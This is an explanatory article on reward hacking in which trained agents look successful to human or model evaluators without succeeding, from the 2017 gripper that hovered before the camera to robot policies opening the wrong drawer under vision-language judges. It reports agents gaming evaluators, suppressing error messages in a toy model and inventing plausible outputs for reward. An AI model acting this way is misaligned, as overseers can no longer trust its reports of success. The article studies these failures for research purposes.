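# Documented cases of learned agents that looked successful to their evaluators without succeeding

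## How feedback training can reward the appearance of success

Many machine-learning systems learn from feedback. The system attempts a task, a person or program judges the attempt, and training makes approved behaviour more likely. This method suits tasks where people can recognise success more easily than they can define it in code, such as doing a backflip or giving a helpful answer. A well-known problem is that the judge may approve a failed attempt, and training then reinforces the failure. In the most familiar example, from 2017, a simulated robot learned to hold its gripper between the camera and an object so that it appeared to grasp the object without doing so. Researchers have since documented related failures in robots scored by vision models, in written answers, in chat assistants and in software agents that report on their own work.

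### The training loop

A *policy* is the learned rule a system uses to choose its actions or words. In reinforcement learning, the policy makes an attempt, the attempt receives a number called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make behavior that earned more reward more likely. The *evaluator* is the person, trained model or fixed program that decides whether the attempt was good, and it rarely has access to everything that happened. The *observation channel* is the part of the attempt that reaches the evaluator, such as one camera view or a final answer without the working.

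The *true outcome* is whether the system did the task, as determined independently of the evaluator under study. A *false approval* occurs when the evaluator accepts a failed attempt, and the *false approval rate* is the share of failed attempts it accepts. If a policy fails 40 times and the evaluator accepts 10 of those failures, the rate is 25%, regardless of how many other attempts succeeded.

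OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post on joint work with DeepMind, describes how a system can be trained with feedback from a human evaluator. The person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. The algorithm uses many such choices to fit a second model, the *reward model*, which predicts what evaluators would prefer and scores the policy during training. The policy learns to increase those scores, and the system shows the person the pairs of clips it is least certain about. A simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 bits of feedback. Giving that feedback took the person less than an hour, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, so most of the training relied on predictions of the person's judgement. Training a policy to score well on human judgements, or on a reward model fitted to them,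 is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

The quantity a reward model learns depends on what the human evaluator can see. The usual assumption is that a person prefers attempt *s* to attempt *s′* with probability σ(β(*G*(*s*) − *G*(*s′*))), where *G* is an attempt's true value, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and β is how reliably the person picks the better attempt. With enough comparisons, an algorithm can recover *G* up to a constant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) keeps this assumption but has the evaluator see only observations, form a belief about what happened, and compare the values expected under that belief. If each course of events always produces the same observations, training then recovers *G*<sub>obs</sub>, which is how good the attempt looks, instead of *G*. The evaluator overestimates an attempt when its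 *G*<sub>obs</sub> exceeds its *G*. The optimal policy under RLHF is the one with the highest average *G*<sub>obs</sub>.

Replacing the human evaluator with an automated one does not remove the problem. Some developers use a *judge model*, a general language or vision-language model that grades attempts. Others use fixed programs such as unit tests, or a *success detector*, which declares a task done when it detects a certain sign. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that all of these compress a complicated goal into a simple score, so quite different behaviours can receive the same score. For example, a flawed grader might give equal marks to a valid proof and a fabricated argument. *Reward hacking* is the general term for earning reward in a way that does not serve the reward's purpose, and one way to do so is to get a grader to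 approve a failed attempt.

### Why training can settle on the easier behaviour

Two behaviours with the same score might seem to have an equal chance of surviving. They don't, and a small invented example shows why.

Suppose a simulated arm is being trained to put a cup in a drawer. After each attempt, the evaluator sees only a picture of the counter. An empty counter earns a reward of 1, and a counter with the cup still on it earns 0. Putting the cup in the drawer takes a grip, a lift and a careful release, whereas sweeping it off the back of the counter takes one push. In 100 attempts, an untrained policy moving more or less at random might sweep the cup off 10 times, put it in the drawer once, and leave it on the counter 89 times.

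Policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, strengthen each behaviour by how often the policy already does it multiplied by how far its reward lies above the current average (its "advantage"). This product appears in the derivations in *Beyond Stationarity* (2023), a mathematical analysis of these methods. In this example the average reward is 0.11, so both ways of emptying the counter have an advantage of 0.89. Training strengthens sweeping by 0.10 × 0.89 = 0.089 and using the drawer by 0.01 × 0.89 = 0.0089, a tenth as much, because the policy uses the drawer a tenth as often.

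The lead then compounds. If the rule is applied in small steps until the evaluator approves 99% of attempts, the policy sweeps the cup off in about 98.6% of attempts and uses the drawer in about 0.4%. The correct behaviour becomes rarer than it was before training, although it earned full reward every time it occurred. Anyone watching the reward would see approval rise from 11% to 99%. The false approval rate rises from about 10% to about 99%, although the evaluator has not changed. A false approval rate measured on an untrained policy can therefore be a poor estimate of the same evaluator's rate once a policy has trained against it.

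This example uses the simplest version of the algorithm, with three fixed options, and real training is more complicated. If the correct behaviour is more common than the imitation at the start, the same arithmetic favours the correct behaviour. But a difficult task usually has an easier imitation, and if the evaluator cannot tell the two apart, the reward will not correct a policy that learns the imitation. A second camera inside the drawer would show the evaluator the difference, so the reward could correct the policy.

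The evaluator in this example takes the empty counter at face value. Lang and colleagues studied a more suspicious evaluator. Their toy agent has to install two pieces of software, and the human sees only a log. For the second installation, the agent can proceed normally, skip the step, or proceed with error messages suppressed. When the log contains nothing about the second package, the human thinks the agent may have hidden a failure or may never have tried. If the human's suspicion of a hidden failure is low enough, suppressing errors becomes the best-rewarded policy. In their simulations, this change happened at the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

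But a suspicious evaluator can also reward the wrong behavior. In a companion example, the agent can install a package quietly or with a long log that the human would rather not read, and a human who distrusts silence ends up rewarding the log. Lang and colleagues call the first failure "deceptive inflation" and this one "overjustification". They prove that, when the same events always produce the same observations, a policy that looks optimal but isn't must show at least one of the two, compared with a policy that is optimal but doesn't look it. A human who knew exactly which policy produced the attempt and reasoned perfectly about its environment would avoid the problem by correctly discounting the appearance. Real evaluators can't do this, because they are still trying to find out what the policy has learned.

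### What "trick" does and does not imply

The policy in the cup example does not need any notion of an evaluator, even though OpenAI's 2017 post warned that policies may "trick the evaluators" and later literature uses similar language. Pushing a cup raises the policy's score, so training makes the push more common.

Whether to call this deception depends on the definition. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and states that a system need not literally have beliefs or goals to qualify. A later survey with the same short title, *AI Deception* (2025), likewise does not require intention. It counts a system's signals as deceptive if they lead the receiver to believe something false and to act in ways that benefit the system. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*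 (2026) takes up a narrower definition, in which the deceiver intentionally causes the other party's decision. That leaves room for a separate category of unintentional misleading, which includes the cup-sweeping arm.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the stronger reading. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Nim once produced a string of sixteen signs asking for an orange. His trainers had hoped he was using grammar, but a simpler explanation was that he kept signing, more or less at random, until he got the treat. Summerfield and colleagues note that this closely resembles reward hacking, and they advise preferring the simpler explanation until something rules it out.

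"Trick" fairly describes the behaviour's effect, because it gave the evaluator a false belief and training kept it for the approval that followed. A false approval alone doesn't establish whether the system also represents the evaluator and aims at what the evaluator will believe.

### What counts as a case

A documented case of learned false success has to pass three tests:

1. Feedback produced the behaviour or made it more common.
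2. The evaluator approved the attempt as a success.
3. An independent check showed that the attempt had failed.

Without a link to feedback, the failure may be an ordinary mistake or something the model copied from its training text. Training would tend to remove a failure that the evaluator rejects. The independent check is the easiest of the three to get wrong, because it has to use information that the evaluator lacked. For example, a second person looking at the same photograph of the counter would also approve it, because the photograph doesn't show that the cups were swept off.

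The most famous example of reward hacking does not look like success. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but gives no direct reward for progress around it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them as they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, even though it caught fire, rammed other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race. DeepMind (2020) explained that the reward for hitting targets had changed the optimal policy to circling.

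This could happen without anyone being fooled, because the score counted targets and the boat did hit them. The developers wrongly assumed that a high score would mean a finished race, and they could see their mistake in a few seconds of video. OpenAI suggested at the time that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling, which seems right. But human feedback replaces the risk of counting the wrong thing with the risk that the person can't see enough to judge correctly, as with the gripper in OpenAI's own account of human feedback six months later.

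### Kinds of record

The evidence for such cases varies widely in strength. Short anecdotes from the people who ran the training are among the weakest evidence. They can establish that something happened at least once, but they usually don't include the number of attempts or a comparison run. Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers who give anecdotes also report how often the behaviour occurred and under what circumstances, since it is easy to pick one striking example from many dull ones.

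In an experiment, researchers can establish the true outcome of each attempt in a known set and calculate the evaluators' false approval rate. If they do this before and after training, they can attribute the change in that rate to the feedback.

*Occamy-1.0* (2026), a developer's technical report on a model for office-style work, discloses that some of the model's synthetic training tasks were impossible. Some required image understanding but gave the model no working service for it, so the model could earn reward for plausible inventions that counted as progress. Only the developer could know this. The report also concludes that the reward hacking it observed came mainly from defects in the tasks and checks, and not from strategic deception by the model. This interpretation may well be correct, but outsiders cannot easily test it. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of evaluation research, Ulurmak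 and Kurban (2026) reasonably argue that a developer's published account of a system can be authoritative about the developer's own declared procedure without being independent evidence of how safe the system is. They add that reported cases of models exploiting their tests are examples under particular conditions and do not provide an estimate of how common such exploitation is.

The remaining records are observations of deployed products. Outsiders can often show that a system reported a success it had not achieved, and sometimes that users accepted the report. They usually cannot see what the developer rewarded, so they cannot show that feedback training led to the false report.

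*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent collection of anecdotes, with 26 stories from the work of more than 100 researchers. The compilers publicly asked for cases where AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and wrote directly to people they thought might have a story. Sixteen of the stories are new, and the other ten come from public sources such as interviews, papers and company posts. The compilers mostly left out staged tests built to provoke bad behaviour and concentrated on surprises that turned up during other research. They also published a list of each story's source.

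That list matters because retelling a case adds no independent evidence. The collection's accounts of CoastRunners and the gripper both rely on OpenAI's own posts. Retellings can also change details. Dharna and colleagues introduce CoastRunners as an Atari game, whereas OpenAI described running it through Universe, its software for training and measuring agents.

A collection like this also cannot show how common the failures are. It doesn't count the training runs in which nothing odd happened, and the selection favours good stories. Its predecessor, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), presents 32 anecdotes chosen from 90 submissions and openly describes the result as a "greatest hits" collection. Every kind of record of false approvals also lacks the cases that fooled everybody, because a case enters the literature only after somebody has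 looked beyond the evaluator's approval and noticed the failure.

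## The simulated gripper that seemed to grasp, and other early cases

Researchers had trained agents from human preferences for years before 2017, mostly on simpler tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the idea up to deep neural networks that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. OpenAI published the gripper case when it announced this work, and the same project produced a Pong player that learned to rally endlessly. A follow-up in 2018 added three more Atari cases. The agents were small and the tasks simple by current standards, which makes it fairly easy to trace each failure from the evaluator's judgement to the policy's behaviour.

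### From choices between clips to a reward

In the 2017 method, three processes run at the same time. People compare pairs of clips, the system refits the reward model to their choices, and the policy trains on the reward model's predictions. Each clip lasts one to two seconds, and the person can pick the better one, call a tie, or answer "can't tell". The system discards the "can't tell" pairs and counts a tie as half a vote for each clip. As the reward model changes, the policy's behavior changes too, which provides new clips to compare.

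The reward model gives a number r̂ to each moment of behaviour. If *R*<sub>1</sub> is the sum of those numbers over clip 1 and *R*<sub>2</sub> the sum over clip 2, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

P(clip 1 preferred) = e^(*R*<sub>1</sub>) / (e^(*R*<sub>1</sub>) + e^(*R*<sub>2</sub>)).

This is the S-shaped curve from the previous section, applied to the difference between the two sums. Equal sums give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Fitting adjusts r̂ to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each choice. If the model predicted 73% for clip 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose clip 1 and 1.31 if they chose clip 2. Chess ratings convert a gap in rating into a chance of winning in much the same way.

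Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because human raters make some mistakes no matter how obvious the right answer is. They also trained several copies of the reward model on different samples of the choices, and asked people about the pairs on which the copies disagreed most. They called this way of choosing pairs crude, and it made the results worse in some tasks.

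Most of the human evaluators were contractors. They got a one- or two-sentence description of each task, took three to five seconds to judge an average pair of clips, and spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each experiment. They had instructions to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only events they saw in it. Limiting judgments to visible events is a sensible way to get consistent answers, but it also makes the reward depend on what the clip shows.

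Christiano and colleagues were partly aware of this. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large torques (twisting forces at the joints), but they removed the penalty because a person cannot see torque in a video. In a pendulum-balancing task, where the pendulum could leave the screen, they told contractors to prefer a clip with a visibly upright pendulum to one where they could not see it. This stops a policy from gaining by moving its failure off screen, at least when the evaluator can tell that something is missing.

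### The grasping robot

OpenAI described the grasping case in two sentences and a short animation, as an example of how its system could produce policies that trick evaluators. A robot that was supposed to grasp items instead put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. OpenAI wrote that it had addressed "this particular problem" by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy for the evaluators to estimate.

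The trick works because a camera image records the direction of each point and loses its distance. In a simple camera model, a point appears at a distance from the centre of the image equal to

*f* × (distance from the camera's axis) / (distance from the camera),

where the axis is the line straight out of the lens and *f* is a constant of the camera. Moving a point closer while shrinking its distance from the axis in proportion leaves it on the same pixel.

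OpenAI gave no measurements, so the ones here are invented. The focal length *f* is 800 pixels, and a ball 6 cm wide is 100 cm in front of the camera and 20 cm below its axis. The ball then appears 160 pixels below the centre of the image and is 48 pixels wide. The two cases to compare are a gripper that has closed around the ball and one that floats 10 cm in front of it.

| | Closed around the ball, 100 cm away | In front of the ball, 90 cm away |
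|---|---|---|
| Distance below the axis | 20 cm, seen as 160 pixels | 18 cm, seen as 160 pixels |
| Gap between the fingers | 6 cm, seen as 48 pixels | 5.4 cm, seen as 48 pixels |
| Width of the whole hand | 10 cm, seen as 80 pixels | 10 cm, seen as 89 pixels |

In both images the ball appears between the fingers. The only difference in the table is that the nearer hand looks 11% wider, which an evaluator can't recognize without knowing how wide the hand should look at the right distance. Overlap doesn't show whether the grasp is real either, because a finger that covers part of the ball is closer to the camera than the ball, and this is also true of the near finger in many real grasps. Movement would help, since a held ball should rise with the gripper, but a clip of one or two seconds may not include a lift.

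### Why more comparisons from the same camera do not help

Collecting more comparisons would not fix this if clips of a real grasp and clips of the hovering gripper looked exactly alike. People would guess or call a tie, so each clip would get half the votes on average, and the reward model would fit those votes best by giving both clips the same total reward. The measured share might be off by about five percentage points after 100 comparisons and by about half a point after 10,000. The extra data would therefore bring the reward model closer to scoring hovering and grasping equally.

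A slight visible difference between a real grasp and a hovering gripper only slightly corrects the reward. Suppose people notice the wider hand just often enough to prefer the real grasp 52% of the time, and prefer the hovering gripper 90% of the time to one that is nowhere near the ball. In the formula above, the first preference corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.08 and the second to a gap of 2.20. A policy that hovers therefore gets about 96% of the reward that a real grasp would add over staying away from the ball. Since hovering is presumably much easier to learn, training does little to push the policy toward a real grasp.

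The way the method chooses questions probably wouldn't flag the problem. It picks pairs for which the predictions of the reward model's copies differ, but all the copies learn from people who watched through the same camera, so the copies can all make the same mistake.

The remedy has to add information that the original image lacked or made hard to use. OpenAI added lines that made depth easier to read. It did not explain where they ran, but suppose that two lines cross the table in the example, 90 and 100 cm from the camera, with the tabletop 23 cm below the camera's axis. The nearer line appears 204 pixels below the centre of the image and the farther one 184. An evaluator who can tell which line the gripper is above, perhaps from its shadow, now has a fixed mark for judging that 20-pixel difference. The lines take almost no effort to add and don't change the evaluator's task. But they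 only help an evaluator who uses them, and they don't provide a second view of a gripper raised above the table.

A second camera removes more of the ambiguity. If it is placed to the side, also 100 cm from the ball, the 10 cm gap covers about 80 pixels, which is wider than the ball. A gripper that lines up with the ball in both images has to be near the ball, because that is where the two lines of sight cross. *Improving Freehand Placement for Grasping Virtual Objects via Dual View* reports that a second view largely mitigated the errors people commonly made with one view when reaching for virtual objects in mixed reality. That experiment concerned people placing their own hands, so it is only an analogy for judging a robot, but it suggests that depth from a single view is hard for people even when they are trying to get it right.

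Even two cameras may not show whether a hand that surrounds the ball is gripping it. A contact sensor in the fingers would distinguish touching from hovering without an image, and a simulator can usually provide contact data with no extra work. But a finger pressed against the table also registers as contact, so a good check would test whether both fingers touch the ball and whether the ball then leaves the table with the hand. A vision model that scores a robot from one camera today can make the same mistake as a human evaluator, because it starts from the same flattened image.

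### What the record of the grasping case lacks

Later writers often cite the 2017 paper for the gripper, but the paper doesn't mention it. Its eight simulated-robot tasks involve running, swimming, balancing poles and moving the tip of an arm to a target. The three new behaviours the researchers taught were a backflip, moving forward on one leg, and keeping level with other cars in a driving game. The appendix prints the contractors' instructions for the robot tasks, and none of those instructions involves grasping. The version Christiano and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference also leaves out the gripper.

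That makes OpenAI's post the only first-hand account. It doesn't give the number of training runs, the share of attempts in which the robot hovered, or the number of comparisons used to train the policy. It also doesn't identify the evaluators or explain how anybody noticed the failure. Perhaps someone looked at the scene from another angle, or the hand looked wrong after a while. It is unclear whether hovering was the final result of training or a stage that the policy might have left without intervention.

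The evidence for the remedy has the same weakness, because OpenAI reported no grasping rate from before or after it added the lines. "Addressed" could therefore mean that the behaviour vanished or that it became less common. A simulator tracks the position of every object, so it could have supplied the true outcome of each attempt. Without those figures the post is anecdotal evidence, though its animation shows what the behaviour looked like.

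The case was not famous at first. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) came out on the same day as OpenAI's post. It repeated the warning that the algorithm depends on the evaluator's intuition but did not mention the gripper.

Later retellings added some detail. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, wrote that the agent learned to fool the evaluator by "hovering" between the camera and the object, and cited the 2017 paper. Two members of that group, Jan Leike and Shane Legg, had worked on the original project, so "hovering" may reflect direct knowledge, or it may just describe the animation. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, has the hand "pretend" to grasp in order to trick the evaluator, which suggests an aim that nobody tested for. The list names the paper but links to OpenAI's post.

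Dharna and colleagues gave a more detailed account in August 2026. In their version, people watched from a single perspective, a person judged from the screen whether the robot was holding the object, and the agent never learned the fine motor skills needed to handle objects. The single viewpoint is a fair reading of the original, and the point about motor skills is a reasonable inference. The yes-or-no judgement doesn't quite match OpenAI's description of the method, in which people chose the better of two clips. Dharna and colleagues also quote OpenAI's sentence about visual cues but omit the words about thick white lines, the only concrete detail of the remedy. Their additions are interpretation rather than new testimony, since the collection relies on OpenAI's post for this story.

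### Pong without fresh feedback

DeepMind announced the same research a day before OpenAI did and illustrated its limits with a different failure. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) showed an agent playing Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth and a player scores when the other misses. The agent kept the rally going without winning or losing the point.

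This case does appear in the paper. Christiano and colleagues tested their method by removing one part at a time. In one variant, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, so the reward model stayed fixed while the policy kept changing. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score any, with extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

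The mistake arose in the reward model, not in the labels. DeepMind's post describes the problem as one of stopping human feedback early, but the paper's Atari comparison used synthetic labels from a program that always prefers the clip with the higher game score, so it could not mislabel a rally as a point. The reward model, however, had to score situations unlike any in its training data. Leike and colleagues explain that the model can then predict too much reward, and the policy learns whatever behaviour gets the inflated prediction. Christiano and colleagues add that the model had captured only part of the true reward.

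A beginner at Pong misses most balls and rarely wins a point, so early clips would mostly show the difference between losing the ball and keeping it in play. A model fitted to those clips could learn that returning the ball is good without learning much about the value of a winning shot. This explanation is a guess, but it fits what the agent did.

The researchers could spot the failure because they could still see the game's score, which they had hidden from the agent. They compared the variants on the true score and made videos of the odd behaviour. The problem did not persist when comparisons arrived throughout training. Agents trained on 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on the real score. The follow-up paper lists their result as 20 points out of a possible 21.

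Pong is a borderline case of false success. The reward model rewarded play that wasn't winning, and the game's score provided an independent check. But a person watching a whole rally would easily see that nobody was scoring. The evidence is stronger than for the gripper because it comes from a planned comparison averaged over three runs, but the paper reports only that the endless rallies happened "sometimes".

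### Atari agents that stopped just short

The follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), produced cases that look more like the gripper. It combined comparisons with recordings of an expert player, so that the agent could start from a reasonable imitation of that player, and trained agents on nine games. A full run used 6,800 comparisons over 50 million steps of play, so the labels covered less than 1% of what the agent did.

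The researchers then took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with continuing feedback. It did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, which all require a lot of exploration. The researchers' plots show the reward model's total climbing dramatically during training while the game's score collapsed.

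Videos showed the agents' behavior, and *Specification Gaming Examples* includes short descriptions of it credited to Leike, one of the experiment's researchers. In *Hero*, the agent took shots that seemed about to hit a spider but barely missed. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent made a move that seemed to lead to grabbing a key but didn't grab it, and the agent in *Private Eye* did the same with capturing a suspect. In each game, the reward model rewarded the approach even though the agent never completed the action.

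Ibarz and colleagues trace this to the timing of the predicted reward. The comparisons cover clips of 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds, and the formula uses only the total reward in each clip, so they give little information about which step earned the reward. For example, the game might award points when the agent takes a key, while the reward model awards the same amount three steps earlier, during the approach. Of the 25 possible clips that contain the moment of taking the key, 22 also contain the earlier step, so the model's total for that event is correct in those clips. Only a clip that begins or ends between the two moments would expose the error, and the system picked its clips at random.

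The reward model's task was even harder because it had to estimate the reward for the next step from a few small greyscale frames, without knowing which action the agent had taken. At that point, a shot about to hit looks very similar to one about to miss by a pixel or two. This mattered little while the agent played well, because a good approach usually ended in success. But a new agent trained against the frozen model could learn approaches that looked good and then failed. It could also plausibly earn more predicted reward by failing, because a key left in place can be approached again. This would explain how the predicted reward rose so much.

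When feedback continued, near misses appeared in the clips as soon as they became common. They were then labeled as worth less than real hits, and the reward model changed to match. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback. Agents with full feedback, plus extra labels that ranked the expert's play above the agent's early attempts, averaged about 35,000 points in *Hero*, 3,000 in *Montezuma's Revenge* and 52,000 in *Private Eye*. Even in these runs, the score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors.

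This is the best documented of the early cases, with a comparison condition, a true outcome that doesn't depend on the reward model, and videos of the behaviour. The graphs of rising reward and falling score show only one run per game, so they are weaker evidence of how reliably the failure occurs. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, reproduced one of these graphs and argued that continuing feedback lets the user spot and correct attempts to exploit the reward model. It also described uncertainty about whether better reward models can eventually close such loopholes in practice as possibly the greatest weakness of the whole approach.

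Evaluators can spot an exploit only if they can tell it from success. The frozen models seem to have come from runs with synthetic labels, which a program generated from the game's score, so a near miss could not be mistaken for a hit. A person watching 1.7 seconds of a small, fast game might well make that mistake. In the gripper case, continuing feedback based on the same camera view would have kept rewarding the hovering hand.

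Experiments by Ibarz and colleagues with human contractors also support the worry. The contractors provided labels about every six hours throughout training and made random mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons. In Pong and the brick-breaking game *Breakout*, they prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points. The agent sometimes did better under the resulting reward model by missing the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalise dying, and the agent became passive.

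The contractors also tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. They meant this to help, but it created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated fruitless movements. New labels kept arriving but did not remove the problem, because the contractors still preferred what looked like progress in a clip of under two seconds. Each human-labelled setup had only one run, so the details may not generalise.

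## Robots judged by models that watch a video

Robot researchers now often use a model to judge a robot's attempts, as a person did in the 2017 grasping case. It is usually a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and replies in text. The model receives a video of the attempt and the robot's instruction, and its judgment becomes the reward. This saves a lot of labour, since one training run can take thousands of attempts. It also makes false approvals easier to study, because researchers can show a model that hasn't changed the same attempt again from another camera or with another instruction.

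### A nut that never reached the peg

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to pick up a nut and place it onto a peg. After every step, they used Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model they had not adapted to the task, to check whether the arm had finished, and they rewarded each "yes". The predicted reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task.

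Gumbsch and colleagues tested the judge on clips cut from three expert demonstrations, with each clip ending one step later than the last. The judge accepted 5.3% of the clips in which the nut was not yet on the peg and 0.6% of those in which it was, so it was about nine times less likely to accept a clip once the task was finished. It could accept a clip that ended as early as the moment the gripper picked up the nut. Because the judge gave a verdict after every step, a policy could collect the reward repeatedly from a pose that looked right.

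The problem is unusually easy to see when the judge gives a verdict at every step, which Gumbsch and colleagues note would be impractical on a real robot. In their main experiments, the judge gave one verdict per attempt, and false approvals still held back learning, but less severely.

Before training, the researchers searched for a better instruction for the judge. A second vision-language model was given a demonstration and some of the judge's mistakes, and it proposed a new wording. The search kept the new wording if it scored better on the demonstrations. The score gave 100 times as much weight to the share of unfinished clips rejected as to the share of finished clips accepted. The final instruction for the nut task described a grey circular object that had to sit fully on a red peg. With that wording, the judge accepted none of the unfinished clips and 14.9% of the finished ones.

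When a physical robot had to put a lid on a pot, a judge with a rewritten instruction trained policies about as well as a hand-made success test. But an instruction fitted to a few demonstrations may introduce a new sign of success for a policy to imitate. For example, the rewritten instruction for pushing a mug under a coffee machine also requires a small green dot near the spout, which the original instruction did not mention.

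### Reward models built for robots

Other researchers have trained vision-language models specifically to score robots. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained one on about 45,000 scored examples. It watches a whole attempt and scores it from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (perfect completion). Most public robot recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues created examples of failure by pairing videos with instructions that the robot had not fulfilled and by cutting other videos off before the end.

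They then used the larger version, RoboReward-8B, to train a real arm. Policies trained on a person's verdicts did better, but the gap was moderate:

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general robotics model | 10% | 45% |

Each figure is a success rate over 20 trials. In separate simulations, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between reward models' accuracy on held-out videos and the success rates of policies trained with those models. They concluded that accuracy on a fixed test set is a useful guide to how well training will go.

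Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, used a much larger collection, with over a million recordings, including many real failures. Their model, also called Robometer, estimates progress and the probability of success after each frame. They also trained it to judge which of two videos better fulfilled an instruction. Some pairs included a video of a robot competently doing a different task, which Robometer learned to score as zero progress.

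Training a real robot arm with Robometer raised its success rate from 20% to 85% in 45 minutes or less, compared with 55% for RoboReward. Liang and colleagues traced the gap to RoboReward frequently giving its top score when the robot did something unrelated, such as picking up the wrong object. The system then ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Robometer was more reliable in their trials, but in a later experiment it made the same kind of mistake.

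### A robot that opened the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counted as a *wrong-object failure* if the robot had pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The researchers read both outcomes from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which the reward model never received.

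The policy had first learned from demonstrations, without any reward model. It succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it for 5,040 attempts. After each attempt, Robometer looked at eight frames and its estimated probability of success became the reward. The researchers compared the policy before and after training on the same 512 test scenes. They repeated the procedure with other rewards, always from the same initial policy:

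| Reward used in training | Change in success, percentage points | Change in wrong-object failures, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| How far the middle drawer really opened | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The control, in the last row, used the same task, training algorithm and number of attempts, but its reward came from the simulator's measurement of the middle drawer. Success rose at least as much as with Robometer, and the change in wrong-object failures was too small to distinguish from zero. All five Robometer runs increased wrong-object failures, by between 9.2 and 13.5 points. With eight runs for each reward, the difference between Robometer and the control was 8.3 points (95% interval about 5 to 12), so the reward model caused the increase.

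Judged by success rate alone, all of these runs were improvements. Luo and colleagues compared the same test scenes before and after training to see where the new outcomes came from. In a second study, with another initial policy and cabinet position, 302 attempts that had failed in other ways became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 former successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training with Robometer had mostly taught the robot to open a drawer and only partly taught it which one to open.

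The published recipe ends an attempt as soon as Robometer's success probability passes 0.6, so Robometer serves as both the reward and the success detector. Among attempts from a smaller side experiment, the probability passed this threshold in 73% of real successes, 89% of wrong-object failures, and under 2% of other failures.

The effect carried over to a physical robot. Luo and colleagues built a matching cabinet for a Franka Research 3 arm and ran the simulation-trained policies on it without further training, with 120 trials for each condition. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. The rate was 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after training on the true signal. The interval for this 14.2-point difference is wide, from about 4 to 25 points, but each of the three Robometer-trained policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the three controls.

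### Why both outcomes grew

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a known formula for training that rewards a policy while penalising it for moving away from where it started. Suppose the initial policy produces outcome *i* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, and that outcome earns reward *r<sub>i</sub>*. Training looks for new probabilities *q<sub>i</sub>* that maximise

Σ *q<sub>i</sub>* *r<sub>i</sub>* − β Σ *q<sub>i</sub>* ln(*q<sub>i</sub>* / *p<sub>i</sub>*).

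The first sum is the average reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved, and β sets the price of moving. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another cannot help, so *r<sub>i</sub>* − β ln(*q<sub>i</sub>* / *p<sub>i</sub>*) must be equal for all outcomes. Rearranging gives

*q<sub>i</sub>* = *p<sub>i</sub>* e^(*r<sub>i</sub>*/β) / *Z*,

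where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each outcome's old probability by its exponentiated reward. As 1/β, the strength of training, increases, ln *q<sub>i</sub>* changes at the rate *r<sub>i</sub>* minus the current average reward. An outcome becomes more common as long as it scores above that average. The policy-gradient rule in the cup example made the same comparison.

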